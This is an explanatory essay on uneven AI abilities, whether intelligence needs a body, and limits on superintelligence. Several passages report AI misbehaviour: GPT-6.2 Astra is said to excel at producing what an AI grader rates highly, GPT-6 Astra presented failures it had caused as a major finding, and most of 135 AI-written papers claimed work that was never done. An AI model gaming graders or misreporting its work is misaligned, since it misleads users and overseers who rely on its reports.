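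A system can also make up for a weakness by working with another system. Mowshowitz quotes several users who find GPT-6.2 Astra unpleasant to work with directly, so they have a different AI model hand it difficult technical jobs. One recommends telling the main model to check that Astra stays on task. The pair's abilities may well be more even than either model's alone, so testing models one at a time can miss what people will be able to do with them together.

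### Many attempts and a checker

The most powerful of these substitutions is to make many poor attempts instead of one good one. It works well only if something can reliably pick out the attempt that succeeded.

Formal mathematics is the ideal case because a program called Lean can check every step of a proof. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that after Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean code to 76,000. Claude could try shortcuts that might not work, since Lean would reject any that broke the proof.

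Most checkers are less reliable. If a system keeps trying until its checker accepts an answer, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

*pa*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

- *p* is the share of attempts that are right.
- *a* is the share of right answers that the checker accepts.
- *f* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

The table assumes that the checker accepts 90 percent of right answers.

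| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Accuracy if 1 attempt in 20 is right | Accuracy if 1 attempt in 1,000 is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 83% | 8% |
| 10% | 32% | 1% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.1% |

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts raise the chance that the checker will accept an answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. Harder problems need a better checker because there are more wrong answers for each right one.

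Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the checker's mistakes being random. If a checker has a consistent blind spot, a long search is likely to find wrong answers that it accepts. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

### Judging research

AI safety research is a useful comparison because some of it is easy to score and some isn't. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents search for methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception. Benchmarks showed how much each method helped, so the agents could discard the ones that failed. Their best methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and the improvement carried over to a model 4.5 times larger.

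Nobody can score a research proposal like this before someone has done the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals anyway. Experienced AI safety researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test includes only the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these judgements 77 percent of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

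With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. Fable 5 is probably worse than the researchers, and it may be barely better than chance.

One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. More seriously, the test measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for it. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses how quickly papers gather citations instead of human opinions, but citations reward fashionable topics as well as good ideas. Tests of research taste may also measure different things. Mowshowitz thinks that TasteVal, on which GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, may instead measure skill at designing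 experiments.

If models do judge proposals this badly, producing more of them won't help much. Suppose a judge compares 16 proposals in a knockout tournament, so the best one has to win four comparisons in a row. A judge that picks the better proposal 77 percent of the time will choose the best of the 16 about 35 percent of the time. At 60 percent accuracy, this falls to about 13 percent, compared with about 6 percent for choosing at random.

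Models also have trouble checking their own research. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, with internet access, powerful computers and no time limit. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who posed the problems. The judge found breaches of scientific integrity in 114 of them, mostly claims of work the system hadn't done. Extra time didn't help, as DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per problem and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra, which did best, typically took 1.3 hours.

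GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so its first place is somewhat suspect. The poor results overall are harder to dismiss, because a judge biased towards its own work would be unlikely to fail so much of it.

### A tie on the index, a gap at work

In November 2026, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.2 Astra matched it within days (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). On this evidence, the two models are about equally capable.

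*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested both models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, with the results graded by hand. Astra met 65 percent of the standard for an employee, and Fable met 82 percent. None of the six models in the study fully met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious handicap for a system that has to check its own work.

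*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in October, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the models' output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Its later analysis couldn't make up for the mistake, because the data were already spoiled. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement.

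The 17-point gap shows that the index doesn't measure something that matters for the work at Epoch AI. The benchmarks behind the index may not test the abilities that the work required, so the gap doesn't prove that a weak ability held Astra back. The tasks also come from a single organisation, and other tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on a legal benchmark that gives zero for any material factual error, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

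Those legal assignments come with a detailed brief, which may explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz describes Astra as very intelligent but very unwise. In his view, it can solve extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted, so it is most useful when someone else has already worked that out. But a good brief can't fully explain the difference. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first overall on a benchmark of 11 valuable fields but found it bad at software engineering, where most people would expect a strong model with clear instructions to do well.

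### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people at some things and falls well below them at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that she groups these systems with superintelligence in a wider category, "hyperintelligence". She thinks that even if developers fixed a chatbot's weaknesses, it would have to lose some of its abilities to resemble a normal person. Anyone who expects a humanlike AI to appear before a dangerous one might therefore miss signs of danger.

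Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that the word "savant" has a bad history as a stereotype of autistic people. Their own term is "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of a mind that works like ours. They distinguish between what a system does and how it does it, so a chatbot could seem familiar in conversation while its internal processes were very strange. They expect strange systems to make strange mistakes, even in subjects where they are brilliant.

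The best-known examples of bizarre errors come from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture in ways that people can't see and make a program mislabel it completely. Critics have taken this as proof that the program never understood the picture, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such programs respond consistently to real patterns in images that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that optical illusions fool people just as badly, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They argue that a bizarre error shows only that a system has a blind spot. By the same logic, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system is good at anything else.

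This is right about isolated errors, and it corrects a common mistake in arguments about AI. But an error that is weak evidence about a system's general ability can still matter a lot in deciding whether to trust it with a particular job. A system that makes an absurd mistake once every 1,000 steps, on average, will finish a 1,000-step task without one only 37 percent of the time. If the steps are separate questions from customers, each mistake spoils only one answer, but if each step depends on the one before, most attempts fail unless something catches the mistake. Strange errors are also harder to guard against than familiar ones. Hospitals use checklists because they know what tired doctors forget, but nobody has a comparable list of the mistakes a new AI model will make.

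### Do uneven profiles even out?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever surpass people at virtually everything. They argue that as long as machines have a different architecture from ours, people will probably keep some strengths that machines lack. It is plausible that a different architecture will make machines' abilities uneven compared with ours, but the argument is weaker as a reason to think some of those abilities will stay below human level. Aeroplanes and birds fly in very different ways, which explains why birds are better at landing on branches, but we can't infer from it which tasks engineers will fail to solve.

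Several of AI's weak points have improved quickly:

- The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. The best system managed 2.5 percent when the test came out and 15.8 percent with Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that gain may come from better software around the model.
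- On a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the new model improved even on tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do.
- Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

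One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI, at least for work on a computer. It says the model is still well behind people in some areas, but that these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts.

Developers also have a strong incentive to work on a system's weakest abilities. When the chances of success for each ability are multiplied together, improving the weakest one raises the overall chance the most, so a company that wants to sell an AI accountant will eventually have to fix whatever makes it fail. But the incentive doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to do so.

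Training works best where there is a reliable way to tell good results from bad. Naam points out that benchmarks also favour tasks a computer can mark, so they make AI look better at messy work than it is. He thinks the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing. Fable 5's weak result on TASTE fits this view. Progress can also reverse. Mowshowitz quotes the media company Every, whose 30-person team tried GPT-6.2 Astra on its real work and called it a step back for writing.

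"Evening out" can also mean either that a system's abilities move closer to each other or that its weaker ones catch up with people's. Suppose people score 5 on both mathematics and judgement, while a machine scores 9 and 3. If the machine improves to 30 and 6, the gap between its two abilities grows from 6 to 24, but it now beats people at both. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires every important ability to rise far enough above human level, but the abilities don't have to be equal. AI is still well below that level on the Remote Labor Index, where even the improved system fell short of the human professional on about 84 percent of projects.

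## Does intelligence need a body?

Most tests of AI take place on a screen. Hendrycks and colleagues left movement and touch out of their definition of AGI. Genewein and colleagues make no forecasts about robotics in their account of superintelligence, although they expect AI's means of interacting with the world to matter greatly. These choices make sense if a mind can work without a body. Many philosophers and roboticists doubt that it can, and some think a system with no body can't be generally intelligent.

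People who say that intelligence needs a body, or "embodiment", can mean three quite different things.

| Claim | What it says | What follows for a system that exists only on computers |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | A body is part of what thinking is | It can't think, however well it performs |
| Developmental | A mind needs a body to learn concepts, causes or common sense | It will have gaps, unless it can learn these things some other way |
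| Practical | Only physical tasks need a body | It could be superintelligent at everything else |

### The body as part of thinking

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), accused AI researchers of following a tradition, from Plato to Descartes, that treats the body as an obstacle to reason. His main argument was about relevance. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But it might matter more that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Experienced gamblers recognise that such facts matter when they come across them. A program would need a rule for deciding which facts matter, then another rule for deciding when to use that one, and so on.

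Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because they deal with the world through their bodies, so situations already seem significant to them. When a classroom gets too warm, the teacher notices the windows without first considering everything else in the room.

This was a good argument against the AI of its time, which relied on hand-written rules. It is weaker against language models, which learn from examples what tends to matter. They still have trouble with relevance, as Epoch AI found when models struggled to pick out the most important results of their research. But Epoch AI's staff presumably learned to do that through desk work, so it isn't obvious that the models need a body to learn it.

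The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more practical case in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He built robots from simple layers of control, each linking sensors to motors. One layer stopped the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. The robots had no central model of their surroundings, because they could sense them again instead of remembering them. Brooks pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and perceive well, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. He concluded that reasoning must be fairly simple once an organism can cope with the physical world.

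Brooks was partly right, since reasoning has proved easier to automate than housework. But he expected reasoning to build on the ability to move around, and AI systems learned to prove theorems without first learning to do that.

Bodies can also do work that would otherwise require calculation. Engineers have built machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer, because the shape and weight of their legs keep their steps regular. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) calls this mechanical computation and argues that "embodiment" is a misleading name for it, since everything has a body. On this view, a computer that calculated the same movements could in principle replace the body's contribution.

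The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, separates a weak version of the constitutive claim, that some thinking partly consists of bodily processes, from a strong version, that all thinking does. The weak version is plausible, and counting on your fingers might be an example.

Chalmers argues against the strong version by imagining a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental images. It thinks only about arithmetic, starting with one plus one and eventually proving that there are infinitely many primes. He sees no contradiction in such a being, so he considers it possible unless someone finds a hidden feature of thought that rules it out. He examines five things that thought might require, including the body, action and links to the environment. For each, he finds a decent argument that some thought depends on it, but not that all thought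 does.

Being able to imagine something is weak evidence that it is possible. In 1700, anyone could have imagined water without hydrogen, though water can't exist without it. The AI proofs of 2026 challenge the constitutive claim more strongly, because its defenders now have to say that a system can solve the Navier–Stokes problem without thinking. They can say this without contradiction, and Chalmers has a word, "schminking", for a process that resembles thinking in every obvious way but lacks its hidden essence. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine that only schminked would still qualify if it far outperformed human thinkers.

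Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a more moderate doubt. In the institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she says that cognitive scientists understand intelligence as much more than solving tasks. The article includes physical interaction with the world among the dimensions of intelligence. In the magazine *Undark*, Mitchell questioned whether cognitive and physical intelligence can be cleanly separated. In many jobs they can't be. A mechanic who diagnoses an engine by listening to it and loosening a bolt uses both at once. But abilities that work together in people may still be separable in machines, and the mechanic could describe the sound to someone who has never held a spanner.

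### The symbol grounding problem

The developmental claim owes most to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière discuss his best-known illustration in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Someone tries to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written only in Chinese, but every definition leads only to more words they don't know. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad's worry that a computer's meanings are "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

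His solution was to connect a basic set of words to perception. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the two kinds of representation this requires. Iconic representations resemble what the senses receive, and let an animal or machine tell two things apart. Categorical representations keep only the features that members of a category share, which makes it possible to recognise a horse as a horse. Other words can then be learned through language. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can understand "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and recognise one on first sight.

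Abstract words may also depend on bodily experience. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued that people build abstract concepts from physical ones through metaphor. We "grasp" an idea, and prices "rise". Such metaphors are good evidence that many abstract concepts came from physical ones, but not that each new learner has to build them that way, since people blind from birth have no difficulty with "I see what you mean".

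*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) goes further and hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. It expects an agent that explores its surroundings to come to understand them, and to receive meaningful rewards and punishments that teach it to adapt. It also notes that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, but this argument is weak because every such agent is also made of living cells.

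Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it has sensors, can act on its surroundings and keeps its identity over time. A character in a realistic computer game could meet this definition, so their hypothesis doesn't imply that superintelligence requires better robots.

Chalmers thinks language can do much of what Harnad wanted perception to do. He imagines giving his pure thinker the ability to read and write. If it reads enough about Barack Obama, it can think about Obama, because the name in the text has a causal history that leads back to the man. People refer to Aristotle in much the same way. Mollo and Millière similarly argue that language models trained only on text can sometimes represent things beyond the text.

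Chalmers doubts that such a being could fully understand red, pain or dancing, and he isn't sure about space. He also accepts that text is indirectly grounded in the senses, since the people who wrote it had eyes and hands. This leaves a weaker version of the developmental claim, in which somebody needed a body to learn these things first, but a machine can learn much of this from what they wrote.

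### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue for a position between the two sides. They define grounding as a consistent, causal link between symbols and something outside them, and embodiment as presence in physical space. They treat anything with the following four properties as intelligent, and argue that a purely digital agent could have all of them.

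| Property | Does it need grounding? | Why it doesn't need a body |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because the agent has to rank some situations above others | Survival is only one example of a long, difficult goal |
| Prediction | No, because statistics are enough | Language models already predict text very well |
| Understanding causes | Yes, because the agent has to act and observe what changes | Software can respond to actions as consistently as the physical world |
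| Learning from experience | Yes, because the agent has to know which results were good | Programs have mastered chess and Go by trial and error |

One example is an agent that has to make a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It could sell code fixes and small programs, find out which earn the most, and do more of those. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past websites that block bots. This is a plausible picture of intelligence without a body, although the agent still depends on a human who has one.

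The weakest step in Ma and Narayanan's argument is their definition of intelligence. If the four properties are enough for intelligence and a digital agent can have all four, then intelligence doesn't need a body. But they also conclude that intelligence does need grounding, which follows only if the properties that require grounding are necessary for intelligence. Someone with a car, a bicycle and a train ticket can get to work, but that doesn't show that getting to work requires a car. They reply that prediction alone satisfies none of the established definitions, but a system might combine prediction with something that isn't on their list, such as deduction. Chalmers's pure thinker proves theorems about primes with no link to anything outside its own thoughts, and it would be odd to call it unintelligent.

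It's also doubtful that the four properties are enough. Ma and Narayanan chose them because they think any agent with all four would satisfy five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. But a program that learns to play one simple video game has a goal, predicts what will happen, learns what the buttons do and improves with practice. It doesn't achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter require, and it may learn far too slowly to meet Chollet's definition. Ma and Narayanan also quote only part of another of the five definitions, by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, leaving out thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly.

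All four properties come in degrees, so the question is how much of each a digital agent can have. Ma and Narayanan partly avoid this question by describing intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, so an agent that operates on the internet needs no feel for physical objects. On that definition, an expert web agent and an expert plumber could both be highly intelligent, but there would be no way to determine which was smarter. This is close to pluralism, and it's an awkward basis for claiming that machines will surpass people in general.

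Their standard for grounding is also fairly easy to meet. They count human ratings of a chatbot's answers as grounding, so the leading chatbots already have some. They concede, however, that AI will probably first become intelligent through embodiment, because rich digital environments are hard to build. This now looks much less likely, because systems without bodies have proved major theorems.

### What people learn without sight or movement

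People blind from birth offer a natural test of what language can teach. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what 20 of them knew about the appearance of animals with what sighted people knew. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and texture, but not about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words, so blind people should have done best on colour if they had simply memorised descriptions such as "elephants are grey". Instead, they seem to have worked out much of what they knew from other facts, for example that a bat probably has fur because it is a mammal.

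A follow-up study in 2021 found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but understood how colour works just as well. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars. They gave similar explanations and made similar predictions about invented objects. Language had taught the blind participants the principles better than the individual facts.

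This is strong evidence that people can understand a property without perceiving it, but weaker evidence that understanding doesn't require a body, because people who can't see still touch, hear and move.

Evidence on whether intelligence depends on movement is mixed. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a striped drum. One kitten walked around while a harness carried the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The passive kittens later failed to blink at approaching objects or to avoid a steep drop, though they recovered within days of moving freely. People with severe muscle weakness from early childhood show no comparable loss of general intelligence. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy in 2002 and found that their average intelligence was normal. Together, these results suggest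 that animals need to move to learn to guide their movements, but that people need much less movement to learn to reason.

None of these people lacked a body entirely. Chalmers thinks a human born with no working senses, not even bodily ones, would very probably never learn to think. That may be true of human brains but not of every possible mind.

### What models learn from text, video and robots

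Models can learn a surprising amount about the physical world from text alone. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who found that text-only models arrange colours and directions in much the same way as models also trained on images. In one of these studies, a large language model given a few examples of "left" in a simple grid could work out how to use "right". Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that a simple formula could recover a place's approximate latitude and longitude from a language model's internal activity as it processed the place's name.

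Models can learn some of how physical objects behave by watching video. In early 2025, researchers at Meta showed video models pairs of clips, one of them physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A model trained to predict the missing parts of natural videos picked out the impossible clip 98 percent of the time on one test. Chatbots that could process video did little better than guessing. The successful model had no body, so learning basic facts about objects doesn't require one, though the chatbots' results suggest that text is a poor way to learn them.

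Meta's next version learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. Nearly all of its training consisted of watching video, but it still needed the robot recordings to learn what actions do.

Even when a model only watches video, a body can shape what the video shows. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model could learn dozens of words from 61 hours of footage recorded by a camera on a toddler's head. The model couldn't act, but the child had chosen where to look and what to pick up.

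There is little evidence that seeing or moving makes a model better at abstract reasoning. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without vision in 2023, both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. Vision raised the score on the quantitative part of an American graduate-school entrance exam from 157 to 163, perhaps because some questions include graphs. It lowered the score on one mathematics contest from 36 to 30. Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues found that images helped small models learn word meanings, but mainly when the models had little text to learn from.

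Chalmers gives a reason to expect this. If someone wrote out everything in an image as text, a powerful enough model could use either version about equally well, because both contain the same information. Enough text may already contain most of the information a model needs to answer questions in words.

Robot data seems to help even less. When Google trained its PaLM-E models on language, images and robot tasks in 2023, the smallest one lost 87 percent of its ability to generate language, and the largest lost about 4 percent. Training on ordinary images and text did make the robots better. These models are old, and nobody has trained one on as much robot experience as text. But if bodily experience were what models lacked for general intelligence, even a modest amount should probably have helped somewhere outside robotics.

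*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) lists embodiment among the essential ingredients of humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. It attributes chatbots' current limits to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. Some of the 2026 mathematical proofs are as intricate as any scientific theory, which is evidence against this view. But mathematics may be a special case, because a theory in physics or biology also has to fit the physical world.

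### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, he attributed it to evolution. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years and now feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we still find it hard. How hard a task feels to us is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for machines.

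Researchers had argued about robots' physical limits for decades. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI pioneer Seymour Papert (1968) ridiculed Dreyfus for suggesting that no computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert turned out to be right, but it took a long time. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table tennis matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. In 2026 Sony's robot Ace beat several elite players in matches under official rules.

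Robots have improved even faster at running. The first robot to finish a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025 took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a humanoid robot from the phone maker Honor won the same event in about 50 minutes, faster than any person has ever run the distance.

Housework is much further behind. In a 2025 contest with 50 simulated chores, the winning system scored about 26 percent, even with credit for partly finished tasks. General AI models are getting better at controlling robots. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the test with a simulated two-armed robot. But it still left about a third of the test unsolved, and simulated objects are more predictable than real wet dishes or tangled cables.

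These results don't fit the evolutionary explanation very well. Balance and running are far older than folding laundry, so they should have been harder for robots, not easier. A better explanation is that balance and running are easier for robots to practice. A company can run thousands of simulated robots at once and score each one by how far it gets before falling over. Nobody can yet simulate every home, fabric and half-open drawer as accurately, and judging whether a room is tidy is harder than measuring a distance.

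Data for training robots are also scarce. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens of text. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need around 85,000 years to read it all. By late 2025, one of the largest collections of robot experience announced, from the company Generalist, contained 270,000 hours, or about 31 years. The comparison is rough, because an hour of video and touch contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, but text contains much more of what people have learned.

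Some skills that people associate with Moravec's paradox do not require a body. Ma and Narayanan list recognising emotions among the tasks that are hard for computers, but Pothos and Widdows cite studies in which chatbots recognised emotional states. Chatbots could learn this skill from the large amount people have written about their feelings, whereas text rarely describes how hard to grip a ripe tomato.

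The paradox still describes AI at the end of 2026, but it seems to result mostly from training, and the gap could close quickly if companies find a cheap source of varied physical experience. Until then, a system that greatly exceeds people at cognitive work will still need human hands, or less capable robots, for many physical jobs and experiments.

### How a body can hold a mind back

A body also has drawbacks. Someone with a body can be in only one place at a time, needs sleep and food, and has to keep the body safe. Fellous and colleagues point out that moving and perceiving always involve delays, which an agent has to compensate for by predicting what will happen. Physical action also makes practice slow. A simulated robot could finish a thousand hours of practice overnight, while a real one needs the full thousand hours and wears out parts.

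Bodily experience can teach the wrong lessons too. In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube. Many drew a curve, even though they had been throwing and rolling balls all their lives. The ball actually goes straight, because nothing is bending its path anymore. Friction also stops most everyday objects when nobody is pushing them, so people naturally conclude that motion needs a constant push, a belief that physicists had to overcome.

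Our intuitions also seem to depend on living in three-dimensional space, which would explain why people are so bad at four-dimensional shape-packing puzzles. A mind that learned about space from equations might find four dimensions no stranger than three, which would help it in parts of mathematics and physics. Chalmers expects his pure thinkers to understand the world mainly through its structure, roughly as physics describes it. They would be missing something, but that might not be a disadvantage for some problems.

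### Lawrence's embodiment factor

Neil Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, describes another limit, which he thinks made people cleverer. An intelligence that can think much more than it can communicate is, in his words, "locked in". He measures this with

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth.

Despite the name, it measures how little of its thinking an agent can share, not how well the agent can move or sense.

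| | Computing power | Communication | Embodiment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | about 10 billion operations a second | about 1 billion bits a second | about 10 |
| Person | perhaps 10¹⁸ operations a second | about 100 bits a second | about 10¹⁶ |

If one operation produces one bit, a computer would need about 10 seconds to transmit everything it calculates in one second, while a person would need more than 300 million years. Lawrence (2026) gives 20 minutes and 5 billion years, so these figures are very rough. The brain's figure is based on the computing power needed to simulate a brain, which may be far more than the brain itself uses. But even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, a person would still need about a trillion times as long as the computer.

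An extreme human case is Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French journalist who was almost completely paralysed after a stroke. The lecture notes *R255* say that he wrote a book in ten months, working four hours a day at about two minutes a word. At that rate he could have written at most about 36,000 words, so he had to choose them carefully. Lawrence thinks everyone faces a milder version of this constraint. He compares a person to a Formula 1 car with bicycle wheels, which needs great skill to get its power onto the road. He compares a computer to a well-balanced go-kart.

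According to Lawrence, people make up for their limited capacity to communicate by modelling one another. In one example, a woman whose mother has been seriously ill sits silently on the sofa. Her partner comes home and, without a word, goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she realises that he knows her mother has died, and she bursts into tears. He can convey so much with one small action because each of them has a detailed model of the other. Lawrence suggests that our complex thinking is a direct result of having to make the most of this limited capacity. Genewein and colleagues build on this idea when they worry that machines may never need abstractions.

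An experiment gives some support to the link between narrow channels and abstraction. In 2008 Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith asked people to learn made-up words for moving coloured shapes. Each participant saw only some of the words and then had to name all the shapes, and the answers became the next participant's lesson. When the researchers filtered out words that stood for more than one thing, the language developed reusable parts for features such as colour and movement over several rounds, though nobody had set out to invent a grammar. Only words that followed a pattern could be passed on when each learner saw just part of the language.

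But the pressure to compress that comes from a narrow channel can't be enough by itself to produce abstract thought. Chimpanzees haven't developed algebra, even though their embodiment factor is probably at least as high as ours. Their brains are smaller, but they also communicate much less.

Lawrence is probably right that people had to compress their thoughts to share them, but a machine can learn to compress because its memory is small compared with its training data. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes, while its training text takes up very roughly 60,000 gigabytes. The model can't store the text word for word, so it has to find patterns that cover many cases at once. A larger model has more room, but still far too little to memorise everything.

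The worry makes more sense for groups of machines. If AI agents shared their internal states directly, they wouldn't have to turn an idea into something another mind could understand, and people might find it much harder to follow them. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run instead sent each other written messages, which made up less than a tenth of their output unless they averaged more than about 4,800 tokens each.

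## What can more intelligence not supply?

A system that surpassed people at every cognitive task, and had all the robots it needed, still couldn't get a signal from Mars in under three minutes or recover a fact that left no trace. It might also have to wait years for the result of an experiment, or fail because nobody would do what it asked.

### Limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence.

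| Source of the limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Sending signals faster than light, or computing without using energy |
| Real time | Hurrying an experiment that nobody can simulate accurately, such as one on a living animal |
| Physical manipulation | Building things instantly, or arranging matter in every way that logic allows |
| Ignorance | Predicting or controlling things perfectly from incomplete and imprecise measurements |
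| Complexity | Solving problems that need more steps than any computer could carry out |
| Logic | Proving every truth, or telling for every program whether it will ever stop |

Computing is still far from its physical limits. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes a theoretical minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation, enough to erase more than 200 million bits at that minimum.

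More intelligence cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth along the surface. In that time, a system that thought a million times as fast as a person could do about 19 hours' worth of human thinking, so a very fast mind would have good reason to keep its hardware in one place.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a program could list leaves some true statements unprovable. This limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a mathematician who works from such rules.

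Genewein and colleagues admit that their list is rarely enough to settle a concrete question. For example, we cannot use it to determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### Computational hardness

Computer scientists have long suspected that some problems are too hard for any computer, but they have proved much less. In the problem called 3-SAT, you have *n* statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether any combination of true and false values meets every condition. Trying them all means checking up to 2ⁿ combinations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that, in the worst case, the number of steps any method needs grows exponentially with *n*.

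AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and OpenAI's proof came with a version that a computer had checked step by step. Many other results about which problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis and lost their support. Anyone who had used it to argue that a superintelligence could never do something would have relied on a limit that didn't exist.

The refutation doesn't make hard problems easy. Suppose a method needed 2^√*n* steps instead of 2ⁿ for *n* statements. With 10,000 statements, the number of steps would fall from about 10³⁰¹⁰ to about 10³⁰, but a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years. Whether 3-SAT has a method whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n* is the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

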